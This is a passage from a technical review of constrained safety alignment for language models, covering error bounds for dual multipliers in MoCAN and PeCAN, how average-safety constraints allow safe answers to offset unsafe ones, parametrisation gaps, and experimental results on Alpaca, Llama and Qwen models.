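The theorem covers only errors in the scores. It assumes that the developer minimises the dual function exactly, using averages over all responses instead of a sample, and that training reaches the tilted policy. It also assumes strict feasibility under the estimated scores.

The bound on the objective also requires the true optimum $\pi^*$ to meet the margin under $\hat g$. This is a strong assumption. Whenever the constraint is binding, $\pi^*$ meets the true margin exactly, so any error that lowers its estimated gain breaks the condition. If errors are equally likely in both directions, that happens about half the time.

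The condition also explains why $\varepsilon_g$ doesn't appear in the bound on the objective. If $\hat g$ underestimates the gain of $\pi^*$ by 0.1, the developer is effectively requiring a margin 0.1 too strict, and the objective falls by about $0.1\lambda^*$. In the worked example with responses A, B and C, raising the margin from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the objective from 0.901 to 0.774.

### An error in the multiplier

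In practice $\hat\lambda$ comes from a finite sample, so it differs from $\lambda^*$ even when the scores are perfect. The theorem doesn't cover this, but the curvature of the dual function does. Average safety under $\pi_\lambda$ rises with $\lambda$ at the rate $D''(\lambda)$, which is at most $G^2/\beta$, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\hat\lambda}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\lambda^*}}[g]\big| \le \frac{G^2}{\beta}\,|\hat\lambda - \lambda^*|.$$

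With $\beta = 0.1$ and $G$ at least 2.7, as in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the constant is at least 73. The safety gain they estimate rises much more slowly, from 0.09 at $\lambda = 0.35$ to 1.20 at $\lambda = 0.50$, or 7.4 points per unit of $\lambda$. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in the multiplier would change average safety by about 0.7, although the rate is estimated from the same 128 responses per prompt as the multiplier itself.

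A developer can combine the two bounds when the scores and the multiplier are both wrong. If $\hat\lambda$ differs by $\Delta$ from the exact minimiser for the estimated scores, the true gain is at least

$$b - \frac{\hat G^2}{\beta}\,\Delta - \varepsilon_g\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{2}},$$

where $\hat G$ is the largest absolute value of $\hat g$ and the divergence is that of the tilted policy at $\hat\lambda$. This still assumes that training reaches that policy.

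The earlier check on $\hat\lambda$ estimates the shortfall more directly, without needing $G$. It uses many more responses for a few prompts, and the slope recomputed at $\hat\lambda$ from this larger sample is the estimate.

### Guarantees from a finite number of labels

Latham and Moharrami assume finitely many prompts and responses. Annotators compare $N$ pairs of responses from the reference model, once for each of the two scores, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Both scores are linear in $d$ known features, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most $B$, so no score exceeds $B$ in absolute value. The constraint is an absolute threshold, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] \ge \tau$.

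They first fit the scores by maximum likelihood, then find bounds $\delta_r$ and $\delta_g$ such that, with high probability, no estimated reward is off by more than $\delta_r$ and no estimated safety score by more than $\delta_g$. This is stricter than bounding the average error $\varepsilon_g$, because the bounds must hold for every response, including those the reference model almost never gives. However, it removes the $\chi^2$ factor.

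Let $\hat\pi_\lambda$ be the tilted policy for the estimated scores, and let $\hat S(\lambda)$ be its estimated average safety minus the threshold. For every $\lambda \ge 0$, their central lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_\lambda}[g] \ge \tau + \hat S(\lambda) - \delta_g, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_\lambda) \le \min\left\{2\delta_r, \frac{\delta_r^2}{2\beta}\right\} + \lambda\big(\delta_g + \hat S(\lambda)\big).$$

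The first inequality follows at once from the limit on the errors. The second starts from the identity behind the closed form, by which any policy $\pi$ falls short of $\hat\pi_\lambda$ on the estimated Lagrangian by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi_\lambda)$. Setting $\pi = \pi^*$ leaves two sources of loss:

- $\pi^*$ truly meets the threshold, so its estimated average safety is at least $\tau - \delta_g$. This gives the term with $\lambda$.
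- Errors in the reward can make $\hat\pi_\lambda$ look better than $\pi^*$ only if the two policies differ, and then the KL term offsets part of the loss. What remains is at most $\delta_r^2/(2\beta)$.

A small error in the reward therefore adds very little to the bound. With $\beta = 1$ and $\delta_r = 0.1$, the first term is 0.005, compared with 0.2 for the linear bound. The squared version is tighter when $\delta_r$ is below $4\beta$. Errors in the safety score are not squared, and their contribution is proportional to $\lambda$. Unlike the theorem of Huang and colleagues, the lemma doesn't require $\pi^*$ to be safe enough under the estimated scores.

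For projected gradient descent with $T$ steps, Latham and Moharrami add the search error to the lemma. If $M$ is the upper limit on the curvature of the estimated dual function and $[0, R]$ is the search interval, the true safety of the last iterate falls short of the threshold by at most

$$\delta_g + \frac{MR}{T+1},$$

and the objective falls short of the optimum by at most the reward term plus $R\delta_g$. More steps shrink only the second part of the safety bound. Once $MR/(T+1)$ is well below $\delta_g$, only more labels help. The bound on the objective is one-sided, since a policy that misses the threshold can have a higher objective than $\pi^*$.

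A conservative variant ensures that the policy meets the true threshold if the limits $\delta_r$ and $\delta_g$ hold. It raises the threshold to $\tau + \delta_g$, finds the multiplier by bisection and returns the upper end of the interval. The loss in the objective is then at most the reward term plus $2R\delta_g + MR^2 2^{-T}$. In the worked example, the threshold is 0.5, because the reference model's average safety is 0. Suppose that $\delta_r = \delta_g = 0.1$ but the estimated scores are exact. The raised threshold is 0.6, which requires $\lambda = 1.339$. The bound on the loss is $0.005 + 2 \times 1.339 \times 0.1 = 0.273$, and the actual loss is 0.127.

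If no policy meets the raised threshold under the estimated scores, the algorithm stops without returning a policy, even though the original problem may have a solution. It will not stop this way if some policy's true score exceeds the original threshold by more than $2\delta_g$.

If a developer uses a margin instead of a threshold, the reference model's average safety must also be estimated, so errors of size $\delta_g$ could count twice and the allowance would be $2\delta_g$.

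### The constant and the reward bound

The limits on the errors have the form

$$\delta \approx \frac{C}{\gamma_B}\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/p)}{N s}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\gamma_B} = 2 + e^{2B} + e^{-2B}.$$

$C$ is a fixed number, $p$ is the permitted probability of failure, and $s$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of the feature differences, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the feature directions. The Bradley-Terry formula gives $1/\gamma_B$, the number of labels needed to estimate a gap of $2B$ with a standard error of one point. The bound treats every label as if it were that uninformative, and the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of $1/\gamma_B$.

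| Bound $B$ on the scores | $1/\gamma_B$ | Multiplier on the number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 2 | 57 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 405 | 164,000 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 490 million |

An appendix gives a refined bound whose leading term replaces $1/\gamma_B$ with roughly $(1+B)/\sqrt{\gamma_B}$. If we ignore constants, the last entry in the table drops from 490 million to about 800,000. The improvement applies only once $N$ is large, because a second term still contains $1/\gamma_B$.

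When the feature vectors have length 1, $s$ is at most $2/d$, so the bound grows at least in proportion to the number of features $d$, which is faster than the $\sqrt d$ in the formula.

Latham and Moharrami tested the method on about 74,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with 768 features from a frozen text encoder. They maximised safety subject to a minimum for helpfulness, the reverse of the usual setup. Each prompt had only its two recorded responses as candidates, so the tilted policy was easy to compute exactly. The average estimated helpfulness was −0.6479 on the training data, just below the minimum of −0.6473, and −0.6287 on the test data, above it.

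The experiment evaluated the policy with the same estimated scores that defined it, so it checks the optimisation but not the accuracy of the scores. It also used an average of the iterates, which the theorems don't cover. With the fitted bound of $B = 116$, the constant $1/\gamma_B$ exceeds $10^{100}$, and the only usable limit on the errors is the trivial one of $2B = 232$.

In simulations with 100 prompts, 10 responses to each and known true scores, the violation and the loss in the objective both approached zero as the number of pairs rose to 3,000. This is better evidence for the theory, but the true scores were constructed to be linear in the features.

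For language models, the hardest assumption to justify is that the true scores are linear in the network's features. Latham and Moharrami point out that fitting a linear layer on top of a frozen network doesn't show this, and that their confidence limits don't automatically apply to reward models whose whole network is trained. Their lemma does apply to any bounded scores, given limits on the errors, but nobody has a credible way to supply those limits for a neural score model on every possible response. Latham and Moharrami also assume exact averages under the tilted policy and a known distribution of prompts.

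### What an average constraint promises

Even with perfect scores, the constraint applies to an average over prompts and responses. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee does not extend to individual prompts or responses, or to a different mix of prompts.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for safe answers that make up for unsafe ones in the average. In their example, a model answers one prompt with a safety score of 10 and another with −5. The average is 2.5, so the model meets a threshold of zero even though one of its two answers is unsafe. They also started training from a model that already met the average constraint, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint produced no gain in safety, as expected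 when the constraint is already slack.

The tilted policy can make such compensation worse. As an invented example, suppose half of the prompts are everyday questions and half are requests for dangerous instructions. Each has a safe answer with safety score 1 and an unsafe one with score −1, and the reference model gives each answer half of the time. The two answers to an everyday question have the same reward, while the unsafe answer to a dangerous request has a reward 4 points higher than the safe one. With $\beta = 1$, different rules give the following policies:

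| Rule | $\lambda$, everyday | $\lambda$, dangerous | Unsafe, everyday | Unsafe, dangerous | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0 | 50% | 98% | 1.66 |
| Average safety at least 0 | 1 | 1 | 12% | 88% | 1.43 |
| At most 10% unsafe overall | 2.71 | 2.71 | 0.4% | 20% | −0.04 |
| Average safety at least 0 on each prompt | 0 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| At most 10% unsafe on each prompt | 1.10 | 3.10 | 10% | 10% | −0.17 |

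Under the average constraint, the model gives unsafe answers to 88% of the dangerous requests, compared with 50% for the reference model. It offsets these with safer answers to everyday questions, where safety does not reduce reward. If dangerous requests later rise from half to 80% of the prompts, the model's average safety falls from 0 to −0.46, while the reference model's stays at 0.

### Other constraints that fit the reduction

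The derivation of the dual function only requires the constraint to limit the average of a number $g$ over the policy's responses, whatever $g$ measures, so that $\lambda g$ can be added to the reward. Such a constraint is linear in the policy. This covers a cap on the share of unsafe responses, with $g$ equal to 0 for an unsafe response and 1 for a safe one, and a limit on how often the safety score falls below −5. A limit on the variance of the safety scores does not qualify, because the variance involves the square of an average.

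If the constraint caps the share of unsafe responses, an extremely safe answer counts no more than a barely safe one, so its extra safety can't compensate for unsafe answers. The cap also makes the multiplier easier to get right, because the scores then span an interval of width 1 and the curvature is at most $1/(4\beta)$, or 2.5 at $\beta = 0.1$. The unsafe responses can still concentrate on certain prompts, as the third row of the table shows.

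Peng and colleagues replace the cost with its positive part, so that every safe response counts as zero, and require the average to be zero. This is equivalent to making every response safe. Their algorithm uses PPO to optimise the reward alone on safe responses and the reward minus a weighted cost on unsafe ones. In their training curves, the number of unsafe responses fell even for the model that already met the average constraint.

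Their constraint is also linear, so the dual function has the same form. However, the constrained quantity is never negative, so no policy can make its average negative. Strict feasibility therefore fails and, as at the highest attainable margin, the best policy exists only as a limit.

The multiplier becomes finite again when the cap on unsafe responses is slightly above zero. In the example above, caps of 10%, 1% and 0.1% require multipliers of 2.71, 3.96 and 5.12. Very strict caps therefore need only moderate multipliers, at least when safe responses to every prompt are reasonably common under the reference model.

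### Limits for each prompt

A constraint on every prompt separately needs one multiplier per prompt. Each $\lambda(x)$ minimises its own dual function,

$$D_x(\lambda) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda\,(g(x,y) - \tau_x)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\tau_x$ is the required average safety for that prompt. The calculation is still easy, since the prompts no longer interact and bisection solves each problem on its own. MoCAN could use the results directly by labelling each pair with $r + \lambda(x)\,g$.

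Using a separate multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for each prompt raises statistical difficulties. The noise in a single multiplier averages out over hundreds of prompts, but each $\lambda(x)$ is estimated only from the responses to its own prompt. Some prompts may have no response that is safe enough. The thresholds also need a zero point for every prompt, unless the developer instead requires a gain over the reference model. After deployment, users send prompts that have no computed multiplier, so the trained network has to generalise from its training prompts.

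Setting a separate limit for each group of prompts is a reasonable compromise. A developer could use perhaps a dozen groups, such as questions about weapons and medical questions. The tilt for a prompt then depends only on its own group's multiplier, so bisection still works for each group. Safer answers in one group cannot make up for less safe answers in another, but they can still make up for less safe answers to other prompts in the same group.

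Even a limit for each prompt applies only to the average over responses to that prompt, so it allows an occasional bad answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* acknowledges that its fixed-penalty objective also enforces safety only in expectation. It argues that enforcing safety on every sample would require a worst-case constraint over all responses, which makes the optimisation brittle.

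## What the trained models show

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested the two-stage method on one fairly old 7-billion-parameter language model. In their most useful experiment, they chose several safety margins, computed a multiplier for each from stored scores, trained a model with each multiplier, and measured how much safer the model had become. The results matched the predictions well. A second group later ran MoCAN and PeCAN on two newer models and got much weaker results, though probably on a different test.

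### The 2024 setup

The reference model, Alpaca-7b-reproduced, gives both harmless and unsafe answers. The search used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each, scored by Dai and colleagues' beaver-7b-v1.0 reward and cost models. The training pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.

All training runs used rank-8 LoRA and batches of 16 pairs. Each run made three passes over the roughly 27,000 pairs, minus a tenth held out for validation, for a total of about 4,600 updates per model. MoCAN used $\beta = 0.1$ throughout, and PeCAN used 0.1 and 0.025.

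The comparison uses three kinds of baseline, all built on the same reference model: DPO on the helpfulness labels alone, DPO on the safety labels alone, and beaver-7b-v1.0, which Dai and colleagues trained with Safe RLHF. It omits Constrained DPO, the closest competitor, and a plain sweep over hand-picked weights.

For MoCAN, Huang and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt in the dataset's test split and scored them with the beaver models. For both methods, they also had GPT-4-turbo compare the trained model's answers with the reference model's.

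### Predicted and measured safety

Huang and colleagues requested eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, which gave eight multipliers between 0.10 and 2.0. The table shows the predicted gain in average safety over the reference model and the 95% interval for the trained model's gain. They report only the interval, so this section uses its midpoint in place of the measured average.

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Predicted gain | Measured gain, 95% interval | Midpoint minus prediction |
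|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 | +0.23 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 | +0.26 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 | +0.38 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 | −0.04 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 | +0.41 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 | −0.11 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 | −0.16 |
| 2.0 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 | −0.20 |

The predicted gains nearly equal the requested margins because the multipliers and the predictions come from the same stored scores. The important comparison is therefore between the requested margin and the trained model's safety.

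Six of the eight predictions fall inside their interval, one of them right at its upper end. In the two misses, at 0.50 and 0.90, the trained model was safer than predicted. The interval midpoints differ from the predictions by about 0.2 on average, on a curve that spans 6.8 points. That is a good result for a calculation made before any training.

If the predictions were exact and the intervals independent, two or more misses out of eight would happen only about 6% of the time, so there is probably another source of error. A likely one is variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which can't capture how much a second run at the same multiplier would differ. From $\lambda = 0.75$ to 0.90, the measured midpoint rises by 1.1, compared with a predicted 0.65. From 0.90 to 1.13, it rises by 0.26, compared with a predicted 0.77. An error in the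 estimated dual function would probably vary more smoothly than that, so the model at 0.90 may just have come out safer than a typical run. Training several models at that multiplier with different random seeds would show whether it did.

At the three strictest margins, the midpoint of the interval lies below the prediction, and the gap grows with the margin. A network that can't quite reach the tilted policy would produce this pattern. However, the evidence is weak, because there are only three points and the gaps are small compared with the width of the intervals.

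The whole interval for the last model lies just below the requested margin of 5.4. A developer who must meet a strict margin should therefore request a somewhat larger one. An extra 0.4 or so seems reasonable for this model and these scores, because the intervals at $\lambda = 0.75$ and above, except at 0.90, extend 0.3 to 0.4 below the prediction.

The agreement at strict margins is also hard to interpret. With 128 responses per prompt and $\beta = 0.1$, the estimated multiplier should be too large at these margins, so a network that fully reached the tilted policy for that multiplier would be safer than predicted. The trained models were slightly less safe than predicted. Either the sampling error is small on real scores, or the DPO fit falls short of the tilted policy by about enough to cancel the effect of the overestimated multiplier.

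A more modest reading, which doesn't depend on which of these is true, is that one DPO fit made the model about as safe as best-of-128 selection from the reference model, though the trained model generates only one response per question. If the softmax weights saturate at $\beta = 0.1$, the predicted gain is roughly the gain from that selection.

All of these safety figures come from the beaver cost model with its sign flipped, the same model that supplied $g$ for the multiplier and the training labels. Huang and colleagues treat it as a surrogate for the true safety score. The experiment therefore shows that the optimisation works on the learned score. If the cost model underestimates the danger of some kind of response, training favours such responses and the evaluation counts them as safe. GPT-4-turbo's judgements are the only outside check for this error.

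### How much an error in the multiplier matters

The predicted gains also show how quickly safety changes with the multiplier. The last column below gives the error in $\lambda$ that would shift average safety by 0.3 points, about half the width of a typical interval.

| Range of $\lambda$ | Change in predicted safety | Change per unit of $\lambda$ | Error in $\lambda$ worth 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
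| 0.10 to 0.35 | 1.51 | 6.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 1.11 | 7.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 1.62 | 6.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.65 | 4.3 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 to 1.13 | 0.77 | 3.3 | 0.09 |
| 1.13 to 1.25 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| 1.25 to 2.0 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.26 |

The rate of change equals the variance of the safety scores among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a rate of 7.4 means a variance of 0.74, or a standard deviation of about 0.86 points, while a rate of 1.1 means a standard deviation of about 0.34. Beyond $\lambda = 1.25$, the responses that carry most of the weight for a given prompt are almost equally safe, so increasing the multiplier further has less effect on safety. Part of this flattening may come from the limit of 128 responses rather than the model.

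A developer who wants a moderate margin needs quite an accurate multiplier. A hand-picked weight of 0.5 instead of 0.35 would overshoot by more than a point.

At strict margins, an error of 0.1 in the multiplier $\lambda$ changes safety by only about 0.1 points, compared with 0.7 near $\lambda = 0.4$. Safety is therefore less sensitive to errors in $\lambda$ at strict margins, where the estimate of $\lambda$ is least accurate.

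The match at $\lambda = 2$ is very weak evidence that 2 was the right multiplier, because linear interpolation predicts a gain of 5.22 at 1.85, which is also well inside the measured interval. The results at 0.35, 0.50 and 0.75 are a much sharper test of the link between margin and multiplier. At those values, the models were between 0.04 points less safe and 0.38 points safer than predicted.

### Helpfulness against safety

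Raising the multiplier $\lambda$ made the MoCAN models safer but less helpful, according to the beaver scores and GPT-4-turbo's judgements. At $\lambda = 0.75$, however, the distributions of both the safety and helpfulness scores were higher than those of the reference model before alignment.

Huang and colleagues show the trade-off only as plots, but their table of multipliers contains enough to estimate how much the objective falls as safety improves. Raising the margin by a small amount lowers the best achievable objective by $\lambda^*$ times that amount, so the total loss is the sum of these reductions along the curve. Linear interpolation between the eight points gives a loss of about 4.9 points as the safety gain rises from −1.42 to 5.39. The first 2.6 points of safety, up to a gain of 1.20, account for only about 0.8 points of this loss, while the last 0.85 points of safety account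 for about 1.4.

The objective also contains the KL penalty, but with 128 responses and $\beta = 0.1$, this term is at most 0.49 in the weighted sample, so nearly all of the loss must be lost reward. These figures describe the estimated optimum, and the trained models' rewards may differ.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to compare the trained model's answers with a reference model's. They took the safety prompts from Dai and colleagues and the helpfulness prompts from one category of AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4-turbo scored the two answers side by side, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won. By this measure, MoCAN was the safest of the compared methods at any given level of helpfulness.

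This is encouraging, but the trade-off curve is almost no evidence for the dual calculation. Anyone can draw such a curve by picking eight weights by hand, labelling the pairs with $r + \lambda g$ and running DPO eight times. The dual calculation adds a prediction of which point on the curve matches a given margin, and only the table of predicted and measured gains tests that prediction.

Some of MoCAN's advantage may also come from better labels. The two kinds of DPO baseline learned from human labels on about 27,000 pairs, while MoCAN learned from labels that the beaver score models generated, and Huang and colleagues note that Safe RLHF used a much larger dataset. The Safe RLHF baseline is version 1.0, which suggests that it is the model from the first of Dai and colleagues' three rounds and not their safest one.

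The instructions for the judge, GPT-4-turbo, also mix helpfulness with safety. The safety template begins with a request to evaluate "helpfulness and quality" and later includes an instruction that an answer that is already safe should try to offer more helpful information. A model can therefore win on safety partly by being more helpful. The win rates also don't measure the constrained quantity, because they count how often a model's answers win, not by how much.

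PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN on the same test at $\beta = 0.1$. This may be because its implicit scores are more poorly calibrated, or because the two methods drew on different training data. PeCAN had only the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, while MoCAN used the beaver models, which had also learned from other data. A fairer comparison would train MoCAN's score models on the same pairs that PeCAN uses.

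### Run time

The claimed saving of at least 25% in running time is based on a comparison with another paper's 20-hour PPO run. That run used a faster GPU, an A100 rather than MoCAN's A6000, which put MoCAN at a disadvantage, but the two runs also differed in data, code and algorithm. Huang and colleagues had no running time for constrained DPO.

If a search in the style of constrained DPO needed ten fits of 15 hours each, it would take 150 hours. MoCAN would replace nine of those fits with a calculation on stored scores. The developer would still have to generate 128,000 responses and score each one twice, and Huang and colleagues don't say whether their 15 hours include this work.

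They had no resources to test larger models, and their expectation that the method will "scale seamlessly" is a guess.

### MoCAN and PeCAN on newer models

Niu and colleagues ran both methods as baselines for their own method, null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO). NSPO trains a model for safety with reinforcement learning but removes the part of each update that would disturb how the model processes ordinary tasks such as maths and code.

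The experiments started from Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two chat models that already refuse most harmful requests. The baselines were trained on the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and NSPO on 40% of it. The models were tested on seven sets of harmful prompts, and the figures below are the percentages of prompts that drew a harmful answer. GPT-4 judged the answers on six of the sets, and a classifier built for SORRY-Bench judged those on the seventh.

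| Benchmark | Llama, untrained | Llama, MoCAN | Llama, PeCAN | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, MoCAN | Qwen, PeCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.36 | 1.09 | 0.38 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.99 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.29 | 3.38 | 3.22 | 2.95 | 3.51 | 3.55 |
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 6.83 | 8.83 | 13.83 | 17.83 | 18.48 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.67 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 36.45 | 12.79 | 41.88 | 41.33 | 45.42 |
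| HarmfulQA | 1.89 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 3.26 | 3.55 | 3.42 |
| ALERT | 3.81 | 4.60 | 3.46 | 8.62 | 8.64 | 8.65 |

MoCAN hardly changed either model from what it was before the additional safety training. On both, the share of harmful answers fell on three benchmarks and rose on four, mostly by less than a percentage point. The trained models' scores on seven tests of general ability also stayed close to the originals, and Qwen's scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school maths) were the same to two decimal places.

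PeCAN had a larger effect on Llama. Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 34% to 13%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75% to 59%, and the win rate on AlpacaEval from 96% to 88%. It made Qwen slightly less safe on all seven benchmarks and left its general abilities mostly intact. MoCAN was safer than PeCAN on six of seven benchmarks for Qwen, the reverse of the result for Llama, so the experiment doesn't establish which method is safer.

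NSPO did better, lowering HarmBench to 0.18% on Llama and 0.50% on Qwen, and SORRY-Bench to 17% and 20%. But its safety signal came from Llama Guard 4, a newer classifier with 12 billion parameters, so some of its lead may come from the classifier rather than the algorithm.

How strongly these results count against the reduction depends on how Niu and colleagues chose the multiplier, but their description of the experiments gives neither a multiplier nor a margin. They ran each method's official scripts with the hyperparameters from its public code. If that meant reusing a multiplier from the Alpaca experiments, it would have been the wrong one, because $\lambda^*$ depends on the reference model. The same margin is much harder to reach, and may be impossible, over a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

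A wrong multiplier can't explain all of these results. A weight that is too low should make a model less safe, as helpfulness-only DPO did on Llama, where harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 7.5% to 57%. MoCAN's models barely changed in any direction. The DPO baselines on Qwen also barely changed, but Niu and colleagues had trained those for a single pass over the data with a very small learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They trained MoCAN with the settings in its own code, so the cause of its small changes is less obvious. The pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF may contain little that a recent chat model hasn't already learned.

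The Safe RLHF runs suggest that the published settings transferred badly in general. On Llama, Safe RLHF produced more harmful answers than the untrained model on all seven benchmarks and lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 75% to 52%. Dai and colleagues had reported that the same method made an Alpaca model safer.

Niu and colleagues also used a different measure from the theory. They counted harmful answers, whereas the theory constrains an average safety score, and a model can raise that average without changing how often it gives a harmful answer. They didn't compare a predicted gain with a measured one, so their results can't confirm or refute the table for Alpaca. They do show that running the published code on a recent chat model doesn't guarantee a safer model. To test the reduction on such a model, someone would have to solve the dual problem again with that model's responses, state the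 margin, and then measure the gain on the same scores.

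## The gap left by a limited model class, and the case for further rounds

The multiplier $\lambda^*$ is optimal over all policies, but a network may be unable to represent the corresponding tilted policy. The model from a single fit can then miss the safety margin, or give up more helpfulness than the margin requires. Li and colleagues raise this objection to the closed form. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) also raise it in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, and return to training the model several times.

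### The parametrisation gap

Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy of a network with weights $\theta$, and let $\Theta$ be the set of weights that training can reach. The parametrisation gap is how far the policies $\pi_\theta$ with $\theta \in \Theta$ fall short of the set of all policies. This gap depends on the training method as well as the network. Huang and colleagues trained only rank-8 LoRA matrices, so their $\Theta$ is much smaller than the full weight space of a 7-billion-parameter network.

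For a single value of $\lambda$, the identity behind the closed form measures the gap exactly. For any policy $\pi$,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = D(\lambda) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)\big],$$

so the network with the highest Lagrangian is the one closest to the tilted policy. The dual function over networks is therefore

$$D_\Theta(\lambda) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} L(\pi_\theta, \lambda) = D(\lambda) - \beta\,\kappa(\lambda), \qquad \kappa(\lambda) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)\big].$$

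If the network can represent the tilted policy, $\kappa(\lambda)$ is zero. Otherwise $D_\Theta$ lies below $D$ by an amount that varies with $\lambda$, and the two functions usually reach their minima at different values of $\lambda$.

The worked example with responses A, B and C, where $\beta = 1$, the margin is 0.5 and $\lambda^* = 1.195$, shows the effect on safety. Suppose the network can move probability between A and C but cannot change the probability of B from its reference value of 0.3. At $\lambda^*$, the best such policy gives A probability 0.440 and C probability 0.260, so its average safety is 0.12, below the required 0.5. The network can meet the margin, but the developer would have to raise $\lambda$ to 1.752.

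The error can also go the other way. If instead the network cannot change the probability of C, the best policy at $\lambda^*$ has an average safety of 0.53, slightly more than required.

Fitting the policy with DPO introduces a further error. When the network can represent the tilted policy, the DPO solution is the best policy for the Lagrangian. In a smaller model class the two differ, because DPO measures closeness through the gaps between paired responses. With B fixed and equal numbers of all three pairs in the data, the DPO solution at $\lambda^*$ gives A with probability 0.49, and average safety drops to 0.02.

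### When no multiplier works

In the example with B fixed, some multiplier still gives the best policy in the class, because any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. The set of all policies has this property too, since tossing a coin to decide which of two policies answers gives a third policy. Average scores are linear in the policy and the KL penalty is convex, so the constrained problem over all policies is convex and strong duality holds.

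Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their probabilities, and there may be no network of the same size that produces the average. Du and colleagues therefore leave networks out of their guarantees and list them as future work.

$D_\Theta$ itself remains convex, because it is still the highest of a set of straight lines in $\lambda$. What can fail is the link between its lowest point and the constrained optimum. Take the same problem, but suppose the network can represent only three policies:

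| Policy | A | B | C | Objective | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.300 | −0.5 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.204 | 0.5 |
| Half C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.511 | 0 |

"Half C" and "Always B" both meet the margin, and "Half C" is the better of the two. It meets the margin exactly, so its slack is zero and its Lagrangian is 0.511 at every $\lambda$. The higher of the other two Lagrangians is always at least 0.548, so "Half C" is not the maximizer at any $\lambda$. The reference model, which misses the margin by 0.5, has the highest Lagrangian below $\lambda = 1.504$, and "Always B" has the highest above it. The difference between 0.548 and 0.511 is a duality gap.

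A fourth policy that mixes the reference model and "Always B" in equal parts would help a great deal. Its probabilities of 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10 meet the margin with an objective of 0.890. A developer could imitate this mixture by deploying both models and sending each request to one of them at random, but half of the requests would then go to the model that misses the margin.

Real networks can represent far more than three policies, so jumps this large seem unlikely, but nobody has shown how large they are for a language model.

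### Training and updating the multiplier in turn

Zhang and colleagues replace the two-stage method with a loop. Three of them, Shuo Li, Osbert Bastani and Dongsheng Ding, also worked on the 2024 method. Each round has two steps:

1. Keep $\lambda$ fixed and train the network to maximise the Lagrangian.
2. Measure the slack of the trained network and take a step of dual descent, which is projected gradient descent on $\lambda$.

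The two-stage method takes the same steps but uses the tilted policy's slack, so it minimises $D$, while the loop minimises $D_\Theta$. Like constrained DPO, the loop needs a full training run for every value of $\lambda$.

The first theoretical result of Zhang and colleagues concerns the difference between the best objective over all policies, $P^*$, and the lowest point of $D_\Theta$. A simple version follows from the formula for $D_\Theta$. Let $\lambda_\Theta$ be the multiplier that minimises $D_\Theta$. Then

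$$\beta\,\kappa(\lambda^*) \;\le\; P^* - D_\Theta(\lambda_\Theta) \;\le\; \beta\,\kappa(\lambda_\Theta).$$

The left side holds because $D_\Theta(\lambda_\Theta) \le D_\Theta(\lambda^*) = P^* - \beta\kappa(\lambda^*)$, and the right side because $P^* \le D(\lambda_\Theta)$. In the example with B fixed, the three values are 0.187, 0.292 and 0.387. The difference disappears only if the network can represent the tilted policy.

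Their second result bounds how far the trained policy falls short, in both the objective and the constraint, when the multiplier is close to optimal. For the constraint, Pinsker's inequality gives a simple version. If one policy has a KL divergence of $k$ from another, their average safety scores differ by at most $G\sqrt{2k}$, where $G$ is the largest absolute safety score. This has different consequences for the two methods:

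- A single fit at $\lambda^*$ misses the margin by at most $G\sqrt{2\kappa(\lambda^*)}$. In the example with B fixed this is 0.61, and the actual shortfall is 0.38.
- At $\lambda_\Theta$, if one network policy is strictly better than the rest, the slope of $D_\Theta$ equals its slack. That policy meets the margin, and no other policy in the class that meets it has a higher objective.
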